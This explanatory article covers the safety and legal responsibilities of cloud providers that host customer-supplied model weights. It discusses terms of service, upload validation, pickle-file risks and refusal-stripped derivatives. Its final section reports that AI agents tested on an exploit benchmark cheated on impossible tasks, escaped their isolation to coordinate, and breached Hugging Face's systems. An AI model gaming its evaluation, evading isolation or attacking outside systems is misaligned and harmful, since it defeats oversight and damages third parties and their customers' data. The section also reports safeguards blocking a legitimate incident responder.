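# Safety responsibilities of cloud providers that host customer-supplied model weights

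## Hosting a model that someone else trained

Many companies that use artificial intelligence rent computers from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or CoreWeave, or pay an inference platform, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, to run models for them. The customer may pick a model that the platform already offers or bring one that it trained, adapted or downloaded. The company that stores and runs a customer's own model is its host. The host did not choose how the model behaves and may know very little about its behaviour. A host's safety responsibilities are the duties that contracts, laws and good practice put on it to prevent harm from such models, and people disagree about how far those duties should go.

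### Weights and what people do to them

A language model consists of an architecture, which describes a long series of calculations, and weights, the learned numbers used in those calculations. The architecture is often public and fits in a short configuration file. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill about 140 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per weight. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

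Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. People usually modify these models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples until they do some task better or answer differently. A full fine-tune can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original.

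An adapter takes much less memory to host than a full model. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training leaves a large weight matrix *W* fixed and adjusts two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Fireworks AI accepts ranks from 4 to 64, according to its upload guide, *Custom Models*. An adapter is useless without its base model, but many adapters can share one copy of the base. Databricks describes an endpoint that loads the base once and applies the adapter named in each request.

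A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, pruning or compression. Most derivatives are harmless, but some lack the original model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware. Because this behavior is stored in the weights, anyone who has them can remove it by further training or by editing the weights directly. People publish the resulting models, often labeled "abliterated" or "uncensored", and the files can have the same architecture and format as the originals.

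Suppose a small firm downloads such a derivative, a 70-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, uploads it to a host and says that its security analysts will use it. This may well be true, since analysts take malware apart, write exploits to test their clients' systems and draft fake phishing emails for staff training, and a model that keeps refusing makes this work harder. An extortion gang would want the same file for much the same reasons and would presumably give the same explanation. How well the host could tell the two apart depends first on which service the customer buys.

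### From rented machines to hosted training

As of December 2026, the firm could choose among five main kinds of service. The table lists them from least to most involvement by the host.

| Service | Who loads the weights | Whose software answers requests | What the host can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw compute rental:** the customer rents machines with AI chips and installs everything | The customer | The customer's | On some clouds nothing inside the machine; on others, what the host's access rules allow |
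| **Customer container:** the customer packages a model with its serving program, and the host runs the package | The container, which fetches them when it starts | The customer's, on the host's platform | Weights, prompts and outputs all pass through machines the host controls, though it may keep no copy |
| **Dedicated endpoint:** the host serves the model on hardware reserved for one customer | The host, from files the customer supplies | The host's | Its software handles weights, prompts and outputs |
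| **Serverless import:** the host runs the customer's model on shared hardware and bills by use | The host, through an import job | The host's | Its software handles all three, even where staff have no access |
| **Hosted fine-tuning:** the customer supplies data or a training procedure, and the host's machines change the model | The host, which often supplies the base model too | The host's, if the customer also serves the model there | All three, and the training data while the job runs |

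Software that runs a model has to hold the weights, the prompt and the answer in usable form while it works. This doesn't mean that the host's employees can look at them, or that the host keeps them afterwards. Hosts make separate promises about employee access and retention.

On rented machines, the barrier to inspecting a customer's model can be technical. AWS designed the Nitro System, the layer beneath its EC2 virtual machines, so that no person or system has any way to read a customer's memory or encrypted storage, and even its most privileged operators cannot bypass this. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its engineers sometimes cannot debug a fault in place and have to reproduce it on other hardware. If a customer put its model on such a machine, AWS would know who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long, but very little about the model.

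CoreWeave, which rents out clusters of AI chips, relies more on rules. It limits employees' access to customer data to "critical operations". It also lets customers encrypt stored data with keys they provide. A system in which the keys never leave the customer's vault is scheduled for limited release in the last quarter of 2026. But CoreWeave also maintains the operating system and intrusion detection on its machines, so the separation between the company and its customers' data looks weaker than the one AWS describes.

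When a customer supplies a container, the host takes over starting, scaling and isolating the model. *Secure model inference*, from the inference platform Baseten, describes loading weights directly into the chip's memory from Hugging Face (the main public library of open-weight models) or a storage bucket. Baseten promises that by default it stores no weights, inputs or outputs, except inputs waiting in a queue. That promise covers only storage. The machine still belongs to Baseten, and nothing in the description would prevent the company from inspecting a running container.

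With a dedicated endpoint, the host receives the weight files themselves. According to Together AI's *Upload a fine-tuned model*, the customer uploads the weights from its own machine, Hugging Face or a storage bucket, and must name the supported base model they derive from. Together AI then automatically checks that the files are in the safetensors format and that the configuration and architecture fit the declared base. The firm's model could pass these checks without any false declaration, because removing refusals need not change the format, configuration, architecture or base model. Hugging Face, which also sells dedicated endpoints, states in *Security & Compliance* that it stores none of the content sent to an endpoint, keeps logs for 30 days and scans model repositories for malware. The malware scan looks for hostile code in the files and does not test what the model will write.

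A host can inspect the traffic of a customer's model. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that when customers deploy derivatives of Amazon's own Nova models on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, AWS runs automated classifiers to look for harmful content, with no human review.

With serverless import, the customer doesn't even have to choose the hardware. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's managed service for AI models, the customer puts the files in a storage bucket and submits a job, and AWS identifies the architecture, stores the model and runs it on demand. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* lists the accepted architectures, including Llama 3.3, and a limit of 200 gigabytes for text models. A 140-gigabyte derivative of Llama 3.3 70B should therefore qualify. AWS's advertisement for the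 service, *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, lists another 70-billion-parameter derivative as a supported import, a Llama model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model.

AWS encrypts the stored model with its own keys. The customer may add a second key, but Bedrock then needs permission to decrypt with it, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. The second key mainly lets the customer stop Bedrock from using the model, by withdrawing that permission. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in a copy from October 2026, describes a "zero operator access" design but also allows for automated abuse detection, with exceptions under which AWS stores or reviews content. A host can therefore build a service whose programs process every prompt without its staff normally seeing any.

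A host can inspect the most when it runs the fine-tuning itself, because it has the training examples as well as the model before and after. If the firm had removed the refusals this way, its training file might have shown it. The host may not have that file for long, though. AWS, for example, keeps no training or validation data on Bedrock after the job ends. The host does keep control of the fine-tuned model. Under Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which applies to the older "classic" version of its Foundry platform, a customer who fine-tunes a model for serverless use has exclusive use of the result and may delete it, but cannot download it. A model's origin can also affect where it may run. Fireworks AI serves adapters for selected base models on its shared, pay-per-token service, but adapters that customers trained elsewhere and uploaded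 can run only on dedicated hardware.

### Who answers for what

Cloud companies already divide duties with their customers under the shared-responsibility model, a standard approach from computer security in which each side secures the part it controls. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) recommends it. When a customer builds on a managed platform, the provider looks after the hardware, operating system, networking and platform software, so a break-in at the data centre is the provider's failure. The customer has to configure the service properly, write secure code and review the data it uses, so it is at fault if it leaves a database open to the internet.

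CoreWeave divides responsibility at the node, a single machine in a cluster. According to a page last modified on 3 December 2026, CoreWeave is responsible for everything up to a healthy node with working chips, drivers and network, and the customer is responsible for everything that runs on it. The page is meant to help customers work out whose problem a fault is before they open a support ticket. The company's security page divides duties more broadly, into eight layers. CoreWeave keeps four of them (physical, network, compute and platform), and the customer gets data, access, applications and a top layer that includes "Legal, Acceptable Use, Privacy Policy Requirements". CoreWeave describes the software that clients choose to run as their "sole responsibility". NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for clouds built on its chips, likewise makes the tenant responsible for complying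 with the law. Under this division, the customer's model is treated like any other workload, and the customer is responsible for anything it generates.

The same allocation appears where the host does far more than supply machines. Microsoft has a preview service through which customers import their own weights into Foundry and run them on Fireworks AI's infrastructure, so that two hosts take part. Microsoft does not evaluate the safety of these models, and it makes customers "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model suits its intended use. (The firm's Llama derivative could not run there anyway, because the service supports only certain Kimi, GLM, Qwen and OpenAI architectures.)

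In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, extended the scheme to AI in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. The framework divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, model provider) and requires exactly one accountable party for each component. The customer's share of responsibility grows with how much of the system it manages. Under infrastructure rental, where CoSAI places bring-your-own-model arrangements, the customer is accountable for the serving software, the guardrails, the monitoring and the safety of the model. On a managed platform, the provider supplies "basic guardrails" and the customer evaluates the model.

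The middle categories of CoSAI's framework don't fit customer-supplied models well. A model imported into Bedrock is the customer's own, which points to the first category, but it runs on a service that CoSAI lists under the second. A host that runs a dedicated endpoint also seems to fill the framework's "AI Model Serving" role, whose duties include monitoring outputs for safety. CoSAI places self-deployed models on SageMaker under infrastructure rental, where monitoring is the customer's job, but AWS does its own monitoring on SageMaker when the model derives from Nova. AWS evidently decides whether to monitor based on whose model it is, rather than on the type of service alone.

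### When the danger is to someone else

Shared responsibility works well when the party accountable for a failure is also harmed by it. A company that leaves its database open loses its own secrets, so it has a strong reason to secure it. In the CoSAI framework's worked example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer, the platform, the application's programmer and the company that deployed the chatbot are each responsible for part of the failure, and all four had an interest in preventing it.

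Suppose someone at the small firm uses its model to write ransomware, which then shuts down a hospital. The hospital has no contract with anyone in the chain. CoSAI defines eight roles, none of them for people outside the system. It makes the model provider accountable for "Model Safety & Security Systems", and its definition of a model provider includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution. Here that is whoever deliberately removed the model's refusals, who may well be anonymous. Guardrails and monitoring fall to the customer, who may be the attacker. The cloud provider's role in model safety is "Support". CoSAI expressly leaves liability and the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and governance policy. Each component can therefore have one accountable party while nobody has the job of protecting outsiders from the customer.

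Hosts have a good reason to stay out of their customers' machines. AWS presents its no-access design as protection against "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure", a protection that benefits a hospital running its own model on patient records. The same design would also hide an extortion gang's prompts, and a duty to inspect customers' workloads would weaken the protection for both.

Another approach is to assign duties by what each party can see. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took this approach when it expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) in November 2024. The guidance concludes that hosting services offering online inference should directly monitor how a model is used and enforce their terms, because they can see and control that use better than services that only offer files for download.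 However, it puts AWS and CoreWeave in a separate class of compute and cloud providers, and its checklist for open models gives this class no tasks.

On that principle, a host that served the firm's model from a dedicated endpoint would have to monitor how people used it, but a cloud provider that rented the firm bare machines would not, even if the weights were the same. A customer with something to hide could avoid monitoring by renting bare machines, and would need only the skill to install its own serving software, since good serving software is free.

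## What the hosts' terms forbid, permit and disclaim

Every customer accepts the host's terms before running a model, whether it rents bare machines or buys a managed endpoint. The terms set out what the host may do about a harmful model and who pays if something goes wrong. Large customers can sometimes negotiate contracts that override the standard terms, but a small firm like the one with the altered Llama model would normally accept them as written.

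Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (10 January 2026) cover a service on which customers train, fine-tune and host models. Together AI updated its terms on 19 May 2026. AWS has a Customer Agreement (1 June 2026) for all its cloud products and Service Terms for particular ones. Microsoft adds a code of conduct for its AI services (version 2.0, April 2025) to its general product terms.

### What customers may not do

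All four hosts forbid illegal use, so using a hosted model to write ransomware for extortion would break any of these contracts. They differ in how much else they forbid. Together AI's list is short and mainly covers material that is unlawful, libelous, obscene or harmful to minors, or that encourages crime. Thinking Machines Lab also bans any use that may be "harmful or objectionable", and decides in its sole discretion what that covers. Microsoft's code has 21 numbered restrictions on use, ranging from social scoring to erotic chatbots, and a separate list of forbidden content.

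The small firm's security analysts would have to read the wording closely. Microsoft bans content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns", which does not rule out writing an exploit to test a client's system with permission. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to transmit viruses or other malicious code through its service and makes no exception for research. Together AI has a similar clause. Both of these clauses were probably meant to prevent attacks on the companies' own systems, but an analyst who asked a model for working malware might break the rule as written.

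The same two contracts would be a problem for a hospital that ran its own model on patient records. Together AI's customers may not send it medical information "of any nature", and Thinking Machines Lab bars legally protected health information, so the hospital would need to negotiate different terms. Since a customer can break the standard terms without harming anyone, their effect depends largely on when the host chooses to enforce them.

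These rules mostly govern how people use models. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a Stanford University study, Klyman (2024) distinguished acceptable use policies, which govern what users may do with a model, from model behavior policies, which govern what the model itself should do, such as refuse certain requests. Neither Together AI nor Thinking Machines Lab expressly forbids a model with its refusals removed, nor does Microsoft's code of conduct. On a plain reading, the firm could upload its derivative to Together AI without breaking any rule on forbidden uses until somebody misused it.

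A few clauses come closer to restricting the model itself. Thinking Machines Lab's customers promise not to use the service to develop a model that violates any law or anyone's rights. That might cover a model trained on stolen data, but probably not one that merely answers every request. AWS's customers promise that their content, which presumably includes uploaded weights, does not violate AWS's acceptable use policy.

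Microsoft regulates the application that a customer builds around a model. The customer has to put "strong technical controls" on inputs and outputs, keep testing the application, and give users a way to report abuse. An application built on a model that refuses nothing could meet these rules if it had a good enough filter. Microsoft leaves the customer to judge whether the filter is good enough and whether imported weights are safe.

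### A right to watch, and no promise to

Thinking Machines Lab has "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do, including their training data, prompts and outputs, through both automated and manual review. Together AI "may monitor" use of its services to check compliance, maintain quality and make improvements, but it doesn't promise to.

AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. The Service Terms for Bedrock describe automated abuse detection "as part of providing the Service", which seems to bring the detection within that exception. Customers must also give AWS any information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance, even where AWS cannot see what they are doing, such as on a rented machine whose memory it cannot read. Under its acceptable use policy, AWS "may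 investigate" suspected violations, which again leaves the choice to AWS.

The Bedrock clause changed at least twice in a month. Under the version of 11 May 2026, Bedrock "may use" automated detection. Under the version in force by 1 June, it "may store" inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations. On 9 June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, AWS changed "may store" to "stores" for certain models listed on a separate page. This is the closest any of the four hosts comes to a commitment, but it covers only keeping records for the listed models. If AWS detects a potential violation, it "may" review those records but does not commit to doing so.

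A host reserves the right to monitor without promising to do so partly because it needs the permission. Thinking Machines Lab also promises to protect its customers' confidential information, so without a monitoring clause it might breach its own contract by reading their prompts. The clause also uses stock wording, and AWS claims a nearly identical right over material that visitors post on its website.

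A promise to monitor would be expensive, and hard to keep on services that store no prompts. It would do little for customers, who are the ones being watched and would rarely sue because the host had failed to watch them. Outsiders are the most likely to use such a promise, since they might cite a broken one as evidence of negligence. The host would therefore take on legal risk and get little in return, except perhaps a better reputation. Klyman makes the same point more bluntly about developers' policies, describing them as a way to shift responsibility and liability to the user.

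Hosts give themselves much broader power to cut customers off. AWS can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose someone to liability or could be fraudulent. Thinking Machines Lab's terms list almost the same grounds. Together AI can act on a breach or a "credible risk of harm or liability", and Microsoft can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

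AWS can also remove a single item, such as a model. It normally notifies the customer and allows two business days to take the item down, but it can skip the notice if the content is illegal. When deciding whether a customer has broken its policy, AWS may consider the customer's procedures for preventing abuse. A firm that logged its analysts' prompts and could show who wrote each one would therefore be in a better position than one that gave them all a shared password.

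### Who pays

The contracts divide the cost of a failure through warranties, indemnities and liability caps. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the customer has the right to use a model. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when someone else brings a claim. A liability cap limits what one party to the contract can recover from the other.

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Together AI | AWS |
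|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer's warranty** | It has the rights it needs to use the model, and will not build one that breaks the law or infringes rights | None about the model | It has the rights to its content, and the content does not violate AWS's acceptable use policy |
| **Customer's indemnity to the host** | Covers claims over fine-tuning, use of any model, and outputs | None | Covers third-party claims over the customer's use, including AWS staff time spent answering subpoenas |
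| **Cap on the host's liability to the customer** | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' payments for the service at fault |

The caps don't apply to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing under the first two contracts, nor under AWS's for customers in the European Union.

Suppose a customer wrote ransomware with a model hosted by Thinking Machines Lab, and a hospital hit by it sued the company. Its terms would require the customer to pay the company's legal fees and any damages. But the company could collect only what the customer had, and a gang that had signed up under a false name would pay nothing.

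Together AI asks for no such promise. It makes customers responsible for their content and outputs, but it itself indemnifies them, up to $1 million, against claims that its service infringes U.S. patents, copyrights or trade secrets. This indemnity does not cover claims that arise from the customer's breach of a model's license.

Hosts will take on more risk for models they know. AWS defends customers against intellectual-property claims over the output of Amazon's own Nova models, with no cap on damages, unless the customer's fine-tuning caused the infringement. It does not offer this protection for models that customers import from elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab disclaims all responsibility for customers' models and for the creation of any model that customers fine-tune on its service.

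### Licenses that come with the weights

The firm's derivative began as a Llama model, so Meta, which develops Llama, also sets terms. How those terms reach the customer depends on who supplied the weights.

When a host offers a model itself, it can require customers to accept the developer's terms. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, anyone who uses a listed model agrees to the terms attached to it. For Anthropic's models these are a full contract with Anthropic, and for Alibaba's Qwen models they are mostly links to license files on Hugging Face. Customers may then pass the terms on to their own customers. Hyland, a software company that builds on Bedrock, does this in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026), which consist largely of a link to AWS's Service Terms and another to the developers' terms. Hyland's customers have to follow the links to learn what the original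 developer forbids.

For some of the models it sells, Microsoft names the developer as an "intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" the extra terms. xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, have this status, so they can act directly against Microsoft's customers without being parties to the contract. Meta's terms forbid using Llama for activities that risk death or injury. They also require customers to indemnify Meta and to put a "Built with Llama" notice on products that use the model or a derivative.

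Black Forest Labs prohibits its customers from removing or degrading a model's content protections, and requires them to filter or review outputs and monitor their own users for abuse. These rules cover the model as well as its user. The general terms that Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab apply to uploaded weights contain no rules of this kind.

When the customer supplies the weights, the license comes with the download and the host leaves compliance to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab is "not party to" the developer's terms and disclaims responsibility for whether the customer obeys them. But it forbids customers to violate third-party terms, so a breach of Meta's license would also breach the host's contract and give the host grounds for suspension. AWS makes customers responsible for following the license of any software they run.

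Together AI likewise leaves compliance to the customer, but adds that the model's terms prevail if they conflict with its own. A permissive license still doesn't seem to override Together AI's bans, though a customer might argue that it does. A license that doesn't mention malware, for example, doesn't conflict with a rule against it.

None of these three hosts commits to checking whether customers follow a model's license. The developer would have to find the breach and act on it, and Klyman gives several reasons to doubt that developers do this often. Developers cannot easily see what people do with weights on other companies' machines. Licenses for open-weight models generally rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. Klyman also cites an argument that developers cannot sue downstream users under Responsible AI Licenses, a common family of licenses with use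 restrictions.

Some licenses restrict the host too. In a blog post that preceded the published study, Klyman quoted the license for Falcon 180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The license barred anyone from offering the model or a fine-tuned version to others as a managed inference or fine-tuning service without the institute's permission. A host that served a customer's Falcon derivative this way might need its own permission, so it would have a commercial reason to find out where the model came from.

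A firm that downloads a model may not easily find out whether Meta's terms apply to it, because people who merge, compress or republish a model can leave out the license file. The effect of a missing license file depends on whether copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled. If it does, the firm still needs a license to copy the model. If it doesn't, the restrictions bind only people who agreed to them, and the firm may not have agreed to any.

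Under the hosts' contracts, the customer bears this uncertainty. A customer of Thinking Machines Lab warrants that it has every license it needs, even if it had no way of knowing whether it did. Together AI could notice the problem, because its upload form asks for the base model. If a customer names a Llama model but supplies no license, the company can infer that Meta's terms probably apply.

### What the Stanford study found about enforcement

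Klyman's study is the most detailed look at how such policies work in practice, although it covers developers rather than hosts and is more than two years old. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models, and found 127 distinct prohibitions in total. Anthropic had 69, the Technology Innovation Institute had six and Together AI, which the study included as the developer of a model called StripedHyena, had seven. All 30 developers banned illegal content, but they differed on topics such as political campaigning, medical advice and weapons.

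This variety is a problem for a cloud company that distributes many developers' models. AWS then carried models from seven developers, counting Amazon. Klyman compared their policies in pairs across the 127 categories, counting a match when both policies had a ban or both lacked it. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six in less than 60% of the categories. To follow every developer's policy, AWS would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Tools for filtering prompts and answers were available, but Klyman found "little evidence" that clouds and other platforms used them to enforce developers' policies.

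Developers disclosed little about how they enforced their own rules. Klyman's blog post drew on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly published reports on their enforcement. It was often unclear whether a cloud company was obliged to enforce a developer's policy.

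These figures can't show how hosts behave in 2026. The June changes to AWS's Bedrock terms suggest that AWS has become more specific about what it stores and reviews, but they don't show how many customers it has investigated or suspended.

Rules can have some effect even if nobody enforces them. Klyman expects most companies to comply to avoid legal risk, and most individuals to comply because they have no interest in producing banned content. That seems right for the small security firm, whose managers would worry about losing their account, but it gives little reason to expect the gang to comply.

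### What an outsider gets

These contracts let the host act to protect outsiders. AWS and Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a customer who poses a security risk to a third party, and Together AI can suspend a customer to prevent harm to a third party. If the hospital traced the ransomware to a hosted model, it could report the customer, but these terms would not require the host to act.

Together AI's and Thinking Machines Lab's terms give third parties no right to enforce them, and AWS's terms make an exception only for those its indemnity clause covers. Such exclusions are standard, but a host can choose to give outsiders enforceable rights, as Microsoft does for xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which supply it with models. Doing the same for victims would be a much bigger step, because the host could not know in advance how many people might be harmed or how badly.

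The liability caps don't bind the hospital, which never agreed to them. If a court held the host liable in negligence, the host would owe the hospital the damages awarded and could then try to recover the money from a customer who had given an indemnity. An honest firm with insurance might be able to pay, but if the customer was a criminal who had disappeared, the host would bear the loss. A host that thinks a court might hold it liable therefore has the most reason to look for customers of the second kind.

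## What happens when a customer uploads weights

A host that wants to find dangerous customers could start by checking the models they upload. Managed services already check uploads before running them, mainly to catch models that won't work and to keep malicious files out of their systems. Amazon Bedrock's import service is a useful example because AWS documents each step.

### From storage bucket to first answer

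The customer first converts the model to the file layout that Hugging Face's software uses. As of August 2026, AWS required the weights in the safetensors format, a configuration file describing the architecture, and the files for the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a model processes. The customer then uploads these files to a bucket on S3, AWS's storage service. S3 accepts files of any kind, and Bedrock reads the model files only when the customer submits an import job.

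According to AWS's *Submit a model import job*, a request needs only a name for the model, a name for the job, the location of the files, and a role (a set of permissions) that lets Bedrock read them. Without the role, someone who learned the address of a competitor's storage bucket might be able to import the competitor's model. The request has no field for the base model, the license or the intended use.

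Bedrock then detects the model's architecture and checks that the service supports it. AWS's instructions for the job mention no other validation of the model. AWS needs the architecture check because its serving software can perform only the calculations programmed into it. It doesn't matter how the customer obtained the weights, and AWS will even accept a model the customer trained from scratch if it supports the architecture.

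The other limits also concern compatibility. AWS limits models that also handle images to 100 gigabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for text models. The context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, should be under 128K tokens. Read literally, that rule would exclude the small firm's Llama 3.3 derivative, because Meta's published maximum is exactly 128K. The firm might have to lower one number in the configuration file, but it would not have to address the missing refusals.

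Next, Bedrock encrypts the model to protect it from theft and stores it. If the customer has added its own key, AWS checks that the key is valid. Bedrock then gets one permission to use the key that lasts until the customer deletes the model, and others that each last for a single operation.

The import takes several minutes. The customer can then see how much computing capacity the model needs before sending it a request. AWS announced this feature in *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import introduces real-time cost transparency* (2025). AWS unloads unused models to save hardware. According to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*, a customer who calls an unloaded model may get an error while Bedrock restores it.

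For a conversation, the serving software also needs a chat template, a short script that marks which words came from the user and which from the model. Bedrock supplies no default template for its chat format, so the customer has to include one with the tokenizer files. Customers can design their own, according to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*. The model can then answer its first request. AWS does not describe testing the model's output at any point in this process.

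### What other hosts check

Together AI goes slightly further than Bedrock by checking each upload against the base model the customer names. The check tests only whether the upload will run on software built for that base, so a modified version that no longer refuses harmful requests can pass.

Fireworks AI also accepts weights in older `.bin` files. When a customer uploads through its API, Fireworks AI confirms that every file has arrived intact and reads the model's architecture, numerical precision and context length from the configuration. If the model handles images, Fireworks AI also runs a sample image through it at startup to catch missing or mismatched configuration files.

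Microsoft offers several ways to host customer-supplied weights on Azure, its cloud. On Azure Machine Learning, its general machine-learning platform, the customer registers a model, defines the software environment and writes the code that passes requests to the model. In an April 2026 guide, Microsoft recommends this method for any open or proprietary model. Because the customer supplies the serving code, Microsoft has less need to check whether the model is compatible.

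Microsoft's newer option, managed compute in Foundry, entered public preview in June 2026. Microsoft runs the serving software itself. It is unclear whether customers could bring their own weights at that point. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (3 June 2026) says customers can deploy weights they trained elsewhere, but also lists "Bring Your Own Weights" as a future feature. Microsoft's documentation from the same month describes custom models as supported.

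Microsoft vets the models it adds to this service from Hugging Face much more thoroughly than Bedrock's import job does. Microsoft reviews each model's license, repairs or excludes any model that needs third-party code to load, compares the weights with the published description, and tests whether the model responds correctly and fast enough. This is practical because Microsoft chooses the models itself and offers them to many customers. However, the tests Microsoft describes cover performance and compatibility rather than harmful answers, and the preview has no built-in content filter.

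### How a model file can attack a computer

Some file formats for model weights can carry instructions as well as numbers. For years, most models built with PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning software, came in files that used pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. A malicious file can therefore run a command as soon as someone opens it, with all the permissions of the program that opened it, and still load a working model. Microsoft gives Python's pickle-reading function as an example of the unsafe code that one of its security scanners looks for.

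Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that loading a weights file would not run code hidden in it. A safetensors file begins with a table that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. A program reads the table and copies the numbers into memory. The file cannot specify a function to call, so an attacker who wanted to run code would need to find a bug in the program that reads it.

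Files ending in `.bin` or `.pt` usually contain pickles. A host can still accept them with some precautions. By default, recent versions of PyTorch block calls to functions outside an approved list. A host can also open the files on an isolated machine and convert them to safetensors.

Safetensors protects only the weights, though, and a model usually comes with other files. Some models include Python code for an unusual architecture, and Microsoft repairs or excludes these models. DigitalOcean's *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)* lists the file types that this smaller cloud company accepts alongside safetensors. The list includes chat templates but not Python files. A chat template is also a small program, so the host needs to restrict what the template can do.

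### What malware scanning covers

Hosts can also scan models for malicious code. Microsoft says in a blog post, *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, that it scans its "highest-visibility models" for embedded malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and signs of tampering or corruption before releasing them. For DeepSeek R1, it also had experts examine the source code and try to attack the system. Dang, a vice president at the security company HiddenLayer, says the company's scanner checks open models before they join the collection that Azure curates.

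According to its documentation for the classic version of Foundry, Microsoft scans the containers of models sold by Azure for vulnerabilities that could leak data, but "not all models available through the model catalog are scanned". Microsoft advises customers to reduce the risk by isolating their deployments on virtual networks and restricting which models their staff can deploy.

Customers can have their own models scanned on Azure Machine Learning, but they have to turn the feature on. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a weekly scan for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets such as passwords. The results go to the customer's security team. The scanner reads many formats, including pickle and safetensors, but not files over 10 gigabytes. The firm's 140-gigabyte model could still be scanned, because publishers usually split large models into files of around 5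 gigabytes.

Like Hugging Face's malware scan, these scans do not test what a model will write, so a clean result would not show that the firm's model was safe for the public. Microsoft also uses "backdoor" more narrowly than AI researchers often do. Its examples are code execution and network calls, while in AI research the word can refer to a harmful behavior that training has hidden in the weights. Microsoft checks for tampering too, but every fine-tuned model differs from its original, so a difference alone does not indicate danger.

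Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action. It also isolates models in virtual machines and treats them as untrusted software, as it does with anything else that customers run. Isolation protects Microsoft and its other customers even when a scan misses something, but it doesn't protect a hospital from ransomware that an isolated model wrote.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

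Hugging Face lets anyone upload models and datasets, so its computers constantly process files from strangers. In July 2026, an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The attacker then obtained credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend.

A large group of AI agents carried out the attack, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose they were. By 29 July, when *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) covered the company's 23-page follow-up report, the agents were known to be OpenAI's models.

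Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 did so, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scoring worked.

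The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the basic facts of the attack.

Hugging Face first reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later identified five customer datasets among the affected data. The post also reports that the agents reached other parts of the company's systems and were active there for about two and a half days.

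Requiring safetensors would not have prevented this attack, because the malicious upload was a dataset and the weakness was in the software that processed it. Hosts that accept models or training data also need software to process uploads, and a flaw in it could expose the data of every customer the software can access, including a hospital that chose the host for its security. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and tightened the controls on its clusters.

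Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves, but it does not see its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

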